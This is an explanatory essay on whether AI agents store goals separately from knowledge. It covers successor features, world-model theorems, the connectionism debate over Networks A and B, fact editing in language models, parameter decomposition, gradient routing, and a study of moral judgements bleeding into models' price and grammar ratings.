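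The second way is to make the policy and the successor features depend on **w**, so that the agent learns in advance what it would do and encounter for a family of goals. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach, which lets the agent take on a new reward without further training. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting policy is optimal if the new reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features the agent has learned. An agent that has learned only about food and water therefore can't use this method to pursue quiet. The agent also still needs goals to train on, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method as only "pseudo reward-free".

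Successor features also make goals easier to change than beliefs. A new goal changes only **w**, but if a corridor is blocked, the successor features of every action that led through it become wrong. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test that psychologists have used to look for this asymmetry in people. Participants learn two sequences of three images, each of which ends in a reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the final images, show participants only the later part of each sequence, and ask which starting image they now prefer. An agent with successor features can handle swapped rewards but not swapped images. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which people had the same kind of difficulty when the sequence changed.

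### Models that keep only what one goal needed

An agent with an explicit model of its world may still lack the facts that a new goal requires. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room half the time and a blue room the other half, and both rooms are worth 1. A simpler model, in which the button always leads to the red room, still gives the right value for pressing it. If the blue room becomes worthless, the true value falls to 0.5, but the model still gives 1.

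Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. They recommend learning a model that is value equivalent to the real environment, because an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use it on details that don't affect its choices. They also prove that as more policies and value functions are added to the set, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. In a world with 20 states and five actions, five policies and 20 value functions are enough to identify the true model if they are sufficiently different from each other. A model that has served many goals is therefore more likely to contain the knowledge needed for a new one.

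MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level, learns a model of this sort. Its training has targets for rewards, values and policies but none for the next state, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three simple games and used the agents' models to predict how well various policies would do. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from those that had generated the training data. MuZero still plays well because its search concentrates on moves that its current policy already rates highly, which its model predicts best. A new goal might require quite different moves, for which the model is less reliable.

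### Goals defined through the model's concepts

Sometimes a goal depends on knowledge but not the other way round. Suppose an agent has a detailed model of a hospital and the goal of keeping patients alive. The goal refers to two concepts from the model, "patient" and "alive". An engineer could replace this goal with that of keeping the corridors quiet without changing what the agent knows about patients. But changing the concepts would change the goal. If the model stopped classifying people on life support as alive, the agent would no longer try to protect them.

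This differs from an ordinary change of belief. If the agent learns that one patient has moved to another ward, it will act differently in pursuit of the same goal. A change in what counts as being alive alters the goal itself, even though nobody has changed the part of the system that refers to it.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a related distinction in its model of rational agents. An agent places intrinsic utility on the things it ultimately cares about, and the utility of everything else depends on these intrinsic utilities and on the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. Suppose someone cares only about staying dry, which is worth 1 to them, and thinks an umbrella gives them a 0.9 chance of it. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.9, the same number as in the junction example. But this person holds the belief and the concern separately, so they can recalculate the number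 when either changes. Most everyday desires depend on beliefs in this way, but that isn't evidence that a person's ultimate goals do.

### Why full separation is expensive

Storing everything separately makes an agent flexible because its goals can be switched. Millidge calls this ability orthogonality at runtime, and he argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that people build agents without it because it takes too many resources. The agent at the junction has only what he calls orthogonality in design. Its designers could have trained it to seek either prize, but they can't redirect it afterwards without more training.

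Besides planning every action, an agent that can switch goals has to learn and retain information that is useless for its current goal, in case it is useful for another. A delivery robot whose only goal is speed can ignore creaking floors, the smell of each ward and the colour of the walls. A robot that might be given any goal can't ignore any of these, and there is no obvious limit to what else it would have to learn. It also can't save effort by specialising in the situations that matter for speed. Systems like the original Atari players are at the other extreme, and editing them later can't recover information they never learned.

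Commenters on the essay replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so the difficulty of switching goals isn't an objection to it. Millidge accepted that the distinction between design and runtime deserved more prominence and moved it out of a footnote. Another commenter suggested that models trained on broad data have a limited form of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that a person in their training data might plausibly have. That seems right for language models. They learn to predict text written by people with many different goals, so training rewards learning facts that no single goal would require.

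### What a general agent has to know

Millidge's argument suggests that narrow agents will often lack the knowledge to switch goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the converse in *General agents contain world models*: an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works, even if nobody gave it a model.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between two ways of achieving a goal. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with a probability of 0.7, and we want to find that number. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than 50 times. A competent robot presses red, because more than 50 openings is far more likely. If we raise the threshold to 80, it presses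 green. By trying every threshold, we find that the robot switches at around 70, so we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

A single stored value couldn't show this, because it combines an outcome's probability with its worth. Here each goal defines success exactly, so the robot's choices depend only on the probabilities.

The theorem limits the error of the recovered probability P̂, compared with the true probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action:

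|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.1 means the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance. With that failure rate and 101 subgoals, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.7 is within about 0.07 of the true value. The error bound shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences or fails less often.

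The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can observe the state completely. The agent must receive its goal as an input, choose its actions without randomness, and stay within the failure rate on every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only *n* of these goals. A second theorem shows that the conclusion fails for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

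Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about the failure rate. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

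Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, are more sceptical about the assumption that an agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and goal alone, no limit below 100 per cent on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. They therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An agent can succeed at most of what it does while being completely wrong about parts of the world that it doesn't rely on, and a new goal might depend on one of those parts.

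Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, as Richens and colleagues note. The agent may not use that model. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every situation and every goal in some large set. We could extract accurate probabilities from the table's choices, but it would have no entry for a goal outside the set and no way to work one out. An engineer could use the extracted probabilities to build a planner for the new goal, but that would amount to building a second agent.

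So the theorem is compatible with Millidge's argument. Both imply that flexibility requires a lot of knowledge, and Richens and colleagues add that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

### Behaviour that fits many goals

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. Their method recovers the model from behaviour and goals. In each case, two of the three are known. Inferring a goal from behaviour is much harder if we don't also know how well the agent pursues it.

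Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Consider someone who always buys salad instead of cake. They might like salad and be good at getting what they like. They might love cake and always act against their own preferences. Or they might not care, and have a planner that makes them buy salad whatever their reward function is. An observer who knew exactly what this person would do in every situation still couldn't tell which description was right.

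Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between these accounts. A realistic account of a human is long because it has to describe many particular biases, whereas the three accounts of the salad buyer are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a realistic account also gives one that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well, but has the opposite goal. (These claims depend on the language used to measure simplicity, and the argument covers only "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.) To choose between the accounts, an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to reason, which behaviour alone can't supply.

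Underdetermination limits what an observer can infer about an agent's goals and knowledge. It doesn't imply that the two are inseparable, which would limit what an intervention can change. Suppose two agents always go left. One has stored only the value 0.9, and the other has stored a chance of 0.9 and a worth of 1. An observer can't tell them apart, but an engineer can change the second agent's goal by editing one number and can't do this with the first.

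Abram Demski discusses another kind of underdetermination in *probability is real and value is complex*, using a theory of rational choice by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Taylor's example of the rainy worlds traded probability against value by rescaling one and adjusting the other. Demski instead plots each event on a graph, with its probability, P, on the horizontal axis and its probability times its value, PV, on the vertical axis. To combine two events that can't both happen, we add their coordinates. An event's value is the slope of the line from the origin to its point, and rotating the whole graph by a suitable angle keeps the slopes in the same order.

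In his example, a traveller can take the left or right path and might be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the traveller's probabilities and values before and after a rotation of 30 degrees, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to one.

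| Event | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path has an average value of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards the averages are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller goes left in both cases. But the beliefs are very different. Before the rotation, Left World had the same probability whichever path the traveller took. Afterwards, its probability is about 25 per cent if the traveller goes left and 69 per cent if they go right.

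The rotation is limited because no probability may be negative, and in this example it must be less than 45 degrees. Whether the rotation is allowed also depends on the choice of theory. In an exchange under the post, Demski accepts that other axioms, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, rule it out, but considers this "cheating". One commenter prefers to derive probabilities from the requirement that beliefs be coherent, before introducing utility. Demski later wrote that much of the point was that an agent can have expected values for everything without having a utility function to calculate them from. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* develops that idea.

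However, a rotation still leaves the traveller with two numbers for each event, a probability and a value. An engineer who could look inside an artificial traveller might find a stored probability of 0.25 and a value of 1 for the golden city, or a probability of 0.11 and a value of 3.73. The traveller would make the same choices with either pair, but in both cases the engineer could change the value without changing the probability.

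## Whether distributed weights hold separate beliefs and goals

A trained network has no labelled number for the value of the golden city. Any lasting beliefs and goals it has must be in its weights, because its activations last only while it processes an input. Similarly, a person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls such beliefs dispositional, meaning that they are usually inactive but can become active, while occurrent beliefs are active at a given moment. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional beliefs and desires, and its activations would encode occurrent ones.

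A language model can also take a goal from its prompt, but that goal doesn't carry over to the next conversation. If a model pursues the same outcome in every conversation, whatever its prompt, the explanation must be in its weights. But each weight usually helps the network respond to many different inputs, and around 1990 philosophers debated whether such a network could have separate beliefs.

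### Propositional modularity

In 1990, people who modelled the mind with neural networks called their approach connectionism. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then people don't have beliefs. Beliefs would be like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. They took no position on whether the networks were good models.

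Their argument starts from a view of the mind that they attribute to common sense and call propositional modularity. It has three parts:

1. Beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
2. Each one has a content that we can state, such as "the keys are in the refrigerator".
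3. Each one can cause thoughts and actions, and on a given occasion some of them do so while others stay idle.

Alice, for example, wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire would be enough to take her to the office, but common sense allows that only the second did so today. Inspector Clouseau is in a similar position with his beliefs. The butler says he stayed at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying.

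Most earlier models of memory fit this view. In a semantic network, for instance, every proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and can check which nodes were active during a search.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network that doesn't seem to work this way. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, it had 73 adjustable numbers, counting a constant for each hidden and output unit. Its task was to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the last eight encoded the property, as in these examples:

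| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

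Ramsey and colleagues argue that no part of Network A stores any single proposition. Many weights and many kinds of hidden activity contribute to each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a role in a particular answer.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one extra node. The weights of Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. A network trained on a slightly different list would differ from both. All of these networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues find nothing in common among the networks' weights.

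They say the argument extends straightforwardly to desires and the other attitudes. However, neither network has desires, since both only classify propositions as true or false.

### Hidden codes, patterns and dispositions

Some critics suggested that the networks might store each proposition separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over a computer's memory, but someone who understands the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such a hidden code, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics need to show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

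Other critics identified each belief with a pattern of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces one pattern of four numbers in Network A, and "Fish have fins" produces another. But you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A pattern of activity lasts only while the network is processing a question, and the network can have only one at a time.

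A network's disposition to produce a pattern lasts, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions can't act separately. When the network responds to one proposition, nothing distinguishes a case in which its disposition towards another proposition contributed from a case in which it didn't.

### Adding eggs by hand

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues trained them separately, so we should expect their weights to differ even if someone could have added one proposition to Network A directly.

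The published codes show that an engineer could have added "Fish have eggs" by editing the weights by hand. The ninth and tenth input units are off in all 16 original propositions, so changing the weights leading from them would not affect the original answers. "Fish have eggs" turns on both of these units and the thirteenth, while "Fish have fins" turns on the thirteenth and fourteenth. If the engineer gave the ninth unit's four outgoing weights the same values as the fourteenth's, and set the tenth's to zero, every hidden unit would react to eggs as it does to fins. The edited network would then accept "Fish have eggs" and reject "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs".

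This edit works because the new proposition happens to use idle inputs. Deleting "Dogs have fur" would be harder, since every input it uses also serves other propositions. The reason lies in the training set, where dogs and cats have a property if at least four of its input units are on, and fish have it if exactly two are. A network that learned this rule would get all 16 propositions right without storing any of them individually, and it would also be right about cats' legs and scales. We don't know whether Network A learned the rule, but it's not surprising if a network lacks separate beliefs when one short rule covers everything it was taught. Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator doesn't follow from any rule, so a network would have to store it in some other way.

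### Two facts in the same two weights

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, where Ramsey and colleagues infer that a belief can't cause anything in the network because no separate part of the network corresponds to it. A cause doesn't have to be a separate part at every level of description. The gene for sickle cell anaemia, for example, has a distinct effect on the body, even if biochemistry has no category for the collection of molecules that makes it up. Egan adds that ordinary computers don't store a separate symbol for every standing belief either, because there are too many. For instance, a person who believes that kangaroos are marsupials also believes that they are marsupials or fish.

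In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues, whom they took to assume that when the units and connections that store one representation are active, every other representation stored in them is active too. Egan describes their network as very simple, with a single distributed representation that can be added or deleted. Ramsey replied that nothing in this network was really both discrete and distributed. He would presumably say the same about adding the proposition about eggs by hand, since that edit stores it in eight weights of its own. He largely accepted Forster and Saidel's criticism of the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common.

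However, the same weights can store two facts that are both distributed and discrete. Suppose the hospital robot estimates how loudly a floor creaks by multiplying two inputs by two weights and adding the results. The inputs are (1, 1) for the east corridor and (1, −1) for the west, and the weights are (4, 2). The estimates are therefore 6 for the east corridor and 2 for the west, and both weights contribute to both. Setting the first weight to zero would change the estimates to 2 and −2. But we can also write the weights as a sum:

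(4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1)

The vector (3, 3) contributes 6 for the east corridor and nothing for the west, while (1, −1) contributes nothing for the east and 2 for the west. Subtracting (1, −1) from the weights therefore removes the robot's knowledge of the west corridor and leaves its knowledge of the east intact. When the robot answers a question about the east corridor, it uses both weights, but its knowledge of the west doesn't affect the answer.

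The method wouldn't work for a third corridor with the inputs (2, 0). Because these inputs are the sum of the other two corridors' inputs, its estimate would always be the sum of their estimates, and no change to the weights could alter it alone. Sharing weights this way lets a network generalise to cases it hasn't seen, but it also prevents some facts from changing independently.

### A test for single causes

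The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to decide which beliefs cause an action without looking for a separate part that holds each belief. On his test, a belief is a cause if the person wouldn't have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and calls an ambulance, their belief that there was a crash is a cause because they wouldn't have called without it, but their belief that cats have fur isn't, because they would have called anyway.

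Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose Clouseau infers from his belief about the train that the butler is lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause.

Experiments on networks can go wrong in the same way. If an engineer deletes Alice's desire to talk to her assistant, she will still go to the office to send her emails, and the engineer may conclude that the edit did not remove the desire. A better experiment would be to delete both desires, check that she stays at home, and then restore each one separately.

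Clark also argues, in *Dealing in Futures*, that to say what someone believes is to describe a wide range of things they can do, which may depend on many inner mechanisms. In his view, the only thing that carries such a belief may be the whole person in their surroundings. If so, beliefs can exist without a separate inner part for each one.

One problem is that a robot with an enormous table of responses might then count as a believer. Clark avoids this by also requiring that a believer be able to recognise its own mistakes in applying a concept and sometimes be conscious of things involving that concept. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, is sure that his cat can't judge that it once misapplied a concept, but says his family would insist that it has beliefs. He thinks philosophers should study what ordinary people mean by belief instead of guessing.

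By then Stich had also come to doubt the original conclusion. Beliefs might exist even if much of the common-sense view of them is wrong, just as the planets existed even though astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about them. He suspected that the question of whether beliefs exist might have no definite answer. Functional separability doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what a system predicts and pursues, whether or not "belief" and "desire" are the right words for this.

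### Facts stored together, with a separate goal

Even if Ramsey and colleagues are right about Network A, it doesn't follow that a network's goals are inseparable from its knowledge. Suppose a robot uses Network A to find out whether an animal has fur, and then multiplies the answer by a separate number. If the number is 1, the robot approaches furry animals, and if it is −1, the robot avoids them. An engineer can reverse the goal by changing that number, without changing any of Network A's answers. The robot can use those answers for its new goal immediately, however thoroughly the network mixes its facts.

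Their argument is about separating one belief from another. If it were extended to desires, it would be about separating one desire from another. A robot that stored 16 desires the way Network A stores propositions might be unable to lose one without disturbing the others, which would matter to an engineer who wanted to remove only the dangerous one. But a system's goals can be separable from its knowledge even if they aren't separable from each other.

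### Editing a fact in a language model

Language models have made it possible to try the test of changing one belief and nothing else on a much larger scale. Chalmers describes the best-known method, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first used a procedure called causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact:

1. Give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations. It answers "Paris".
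2. Run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer gives that answer.
3. Restore the original activations at one place at a time, and see which ones bring back "Paris".

Activations just before the output naturally mattered most, but some in a middle layer also had a large effect. The researchers then changed that layer's weights so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also gave some answers that followed from the new fact, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

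Changing one belief can change others that depend on it. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, and they complicate the idea of changing one belief and nothing else. As Egan points out, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him. An edit that changed only a single sentence would therefore fail, as would one that changed too much, such as by moving every French monument to Italy.

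By this standard, the edits were only partly successful. Chalmers cites work showing that an edited model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked which tower is in Rome. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, and the models handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He concludes that the method doesn't seem to reveal a robust representation of the fact. It may change a link from one phrase to another rather than a belief about where the tower is.

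These experiments concern only facts. A model that places the tower in Rome and still helps a tourist reach it has presumably kept its goal, but the experiments were not designed to check this. Chalmers notes that causal tracing doesn't yet apply to desires or goals, and suggests extending it with sentences such as "My goal is that ...". An edit based on such a sentence might change only the model's statements about its goal, so the experimenters would also have to check its behavior.

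### Splitting the weights into components

In the example of the two corridors, we could separate the facts because we knew the inputs in advance. Parameter decomposition tries to find such a sum for a trained network without knowing what it has learned. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an early version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Write the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which may include weights from any layer.
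2. For each input, estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Run the network with only the few most important components, and compare the result with the original output.
4. Adjust the components to make the two outputs more alike, while keeping the sum equal to the original weights and each component as simple as possible.

If this works, a few components are enough to explain the output for any one input, and the rest are inactive. This is close to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

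The AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested the method on three small networks with known mechanisms. One had features in superposition, and the other two performed more computations than they had neurons. The method mostly separated the mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some of them.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needs less compute and is easier to tune. It divides the weights into smaller pieces, each of which responds to activity along one direction in a layer and produces activity along another. Shi and colleagues note that each piece lies within a single weight matrix, so researchers have to group several pieces to recover a mechanism that spans more than one layer. Researchers already knew the correct groups in the small test networks. A goal that affects most of what a system does would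 probably span many layers, and nobody would know its correct group in advance.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the method to a real but small language model, with four layers and about 67 million parameters. They divided about 28 million of these parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed half, twice or four times as many pieces. With another method, which approximates parts of the network instead of dividing its weights, the number in use grew with the number allowed. The stable count is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network's structure and not just the researchers' settings.

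Their method also tests more strictly whether a piece is idle. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination. The network's output should stay the same whatever the search finds. The finished decomposition only partly met this standard. Shi and colleagues report that 320 search steps could still find combinations of these pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

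This gives critics of Ramsey and colleagues much more than a bare possibility, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A piece that helps the model predict text need not correspond to a proposition such as "Dogs have fur". Shi and colleagues also report doubts about whether a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights, as all these methods assume.

### Goals that are always active

Parameter decomposition faces a particular problem with goals. It separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which one is active and another is not, but a standing goal may be active on every input. Suppose a network's weights are the sum of a component **G** for its goal and a component **S** for a skill, and it always uses both. For any set of weights **X**,

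**G** + **S** = (**G** + **X**) + (**S** − **X**)

Both sides produce the same output on every input, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which division is right. The preference for simple components would rule out some choices of **X**, but it might not favour the true division. On the LessWrong page announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one contributor writes that if many circuits in a layer were active on every part of every prompt, the method "would have trouble teasing those circuits apart from each other".

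A network needs the facts about Rome or the west corridor only occasionally, so the method might separate them from each other and from a goal. It might still fail to separate a goal from general skills such as planning. A system that has pursued several goals should be easier to decompose, because it would use different goals on different inputs.

Once researchers have useful components, they can edit them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers changed a model's parameters by hand to alter how it works. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, retrained selected pieces of the weights. Performance improved once its author restricted the training to a single piece that concerned only German. The test was small and exploratory, and it did not involve a goal, but the result suggests that training can sometimes target a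 component that researchers have already identified.

### Deciding in advance where training puts things

Engineers can also try to create the separation during training. Normally, every training example can change every weight. An engineer can instead reserve some weights for one capability and control which examples may change them. In the simplest version, the change to weight *i* after an example *x* is

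Δwᵢ = −η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the network's error on the example, ∂L/∂wᵢ is how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. The mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Gradient routing is one family of such methods. To confine a model's knowledge of German, for example, the engineer could let German text change only the reserved weights, and later set those weights to zero.

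This doesn't guarantee a clean separation. Training on unlabelled German phrases in other texts could still store some German in the remaining weights, and the rest of the network might come to rely on the reserved weights for other things. The engineer would have to test for both. Success would show that a network can keep a capability in chosen weights, but not that networks do so when nobody arranges it.

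Goals would be harder to confine than German because examples that teach only a goal are hard to find. If an engineer rewards the hospital robot for quiet driving, each reward can strengthen its preference for quiet and also teach it which floors creak. If the reserved weights stored both, deleting them would remove the knowledge along with the goal. The engineer could first teach the robot about the floors without rewarding quiet, and then let the rewarded examples change only the reserved weights. By then the robot would have less to learn about creaking, so those weights would be more likely to hold only the goal.

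## Experiments that change values or beliefs and measure the other

Most language models learned their goals and knowledge together, with no weights reserved for either. Researchers can still test whether the two are separable by changing one and measuring the other. In the ideal experiment, the model would pursue a new goal even in unfamiliar situations, give the same factual answers as before, and use its existing knowledge to pursue the new goal. These are the three conditions of functional separability, and the experiments closest to this ideal each test only some of them.

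### Moral judgements that affect prices

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices, as people easily do. The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, such as selling fake cancer drugs or donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors, making a set of 68. In a second set of 68, the grammar was correct but each sentence mentioned an object with a known retail price. For example, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

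Morality therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second. People's moral ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with their grammar ratings, and the same correlation with the objects' prices.

The researchers then had models rate the sentences, ten at a time, on a scale from −10 to 10. Economic ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with real prices. The model tended to rate objects as cheaper when the sentence also described a crime. Morality also affected its grammar ratings. A grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop got −3.77 for grammar, while one about spending retirement savings on clean water projects got 9.29.

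The influence ran only one way. An expensive watch didn't raise the model's moral rating of a deed, even though a bad deed lowered its rating of the watch. The same model's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human moral ratings and almost none with grammar or price.

The table shows how much the models differed. A model that kept the qualities apart would have high figures in the second and fourth columns and near-zero ones in the third and fifth. The comparison with price uses log price and gives 0.30 for Qwen2.5 7B.

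| Model | Grammar ratings with grammar | Grammar ratings with morality | Price ratings with price | Price ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
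| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The two closed models at the bottom kept grammar separate from morality, but they didn't keep price separate from it. Size made almost no difference, but models from the same family tended to resemble each other, so how a developer trains its models may matter more. Cho and colleagues found the overlap inside three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so this training can't be the only cause. They suspect that the overlap begins with ordinary language, since people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects.

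The test sentences probably make the problem look worse than it is, because nearly all of them contain strong moral content, such as kidney donations or fake cancer drugs. Interference does less harm when it is rare, and a model pricing watches from a catalogue would have much less moral content to suppress.

### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues found a direction for morality inside the models by averaging the activations for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracting the average for 48 about bad ones. They found directions for grammar and price in a similar way. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in layer 17. The model's final price ratings rose with morality, the opposite of what the correlation in layer 17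 alone would have suggested.

They then tested whether the moral direction was causing the errors. Ordinary directional ablation didn't reliably change the models' moral ratings, so the researchers subtracted the moral component twice:

**a** − 2(**a** · **d**)**d**

This reverses the moral component instead of removing it. If a sentence's activation vector has a value of 3 along the direction, the edit changes that value to −3.

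The edit made the other ratings more accurate. At the best layer in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also moved closer to human ones. On a separate set of moral scenarios, agreement with human moral judgements fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings unrelated to value, such as animal sizes, didn't change. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern.

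It is a little odd that a reversal helped. Suppose the model's price rating is the true price plus twice the morality of the action:

rating = price + 2 × morality

Reversing the direction could work better than removing it once if only half of the moral influence went through that direction and the rest reached the answer by another route, such as a different layer. Removing the direction once would then leave price + morality, while reversing it would give price + morality − morality, and the two errors would cancel. If all of the influence went through the direction, reversing it would give price − 2 × morality, which is as misleading as the unedited answer. Cho and colleagues aren't sure why single ablation was too weak, but suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, an engineer couldn't count on the errors cancelling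 for other sentences.

The result shows that moral content interfered with the model's price ratings, but also that morality and price were partly separable in the model. The edit supplied no information about prices, so the model must already have had better information than its ratings suggested. If morality and price had existed only as one merged number, no reversal could have recovered the price.

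### Judging value and pursuing it

By the definitions used so far, a moral rating is part of a model's knowledge because it is an answer to a question. Someone who sells fake cancer drugs may know that most people would rate this near −10. Cho and colleagues changed one judgement and measured another, much as RAVEL changes a city's country and checks its language. The experiment resembles a test of the second condition, with moral judgement in place of the goal. Strictly speaking, the edit failed that test because the price ratings changed, though they improved.

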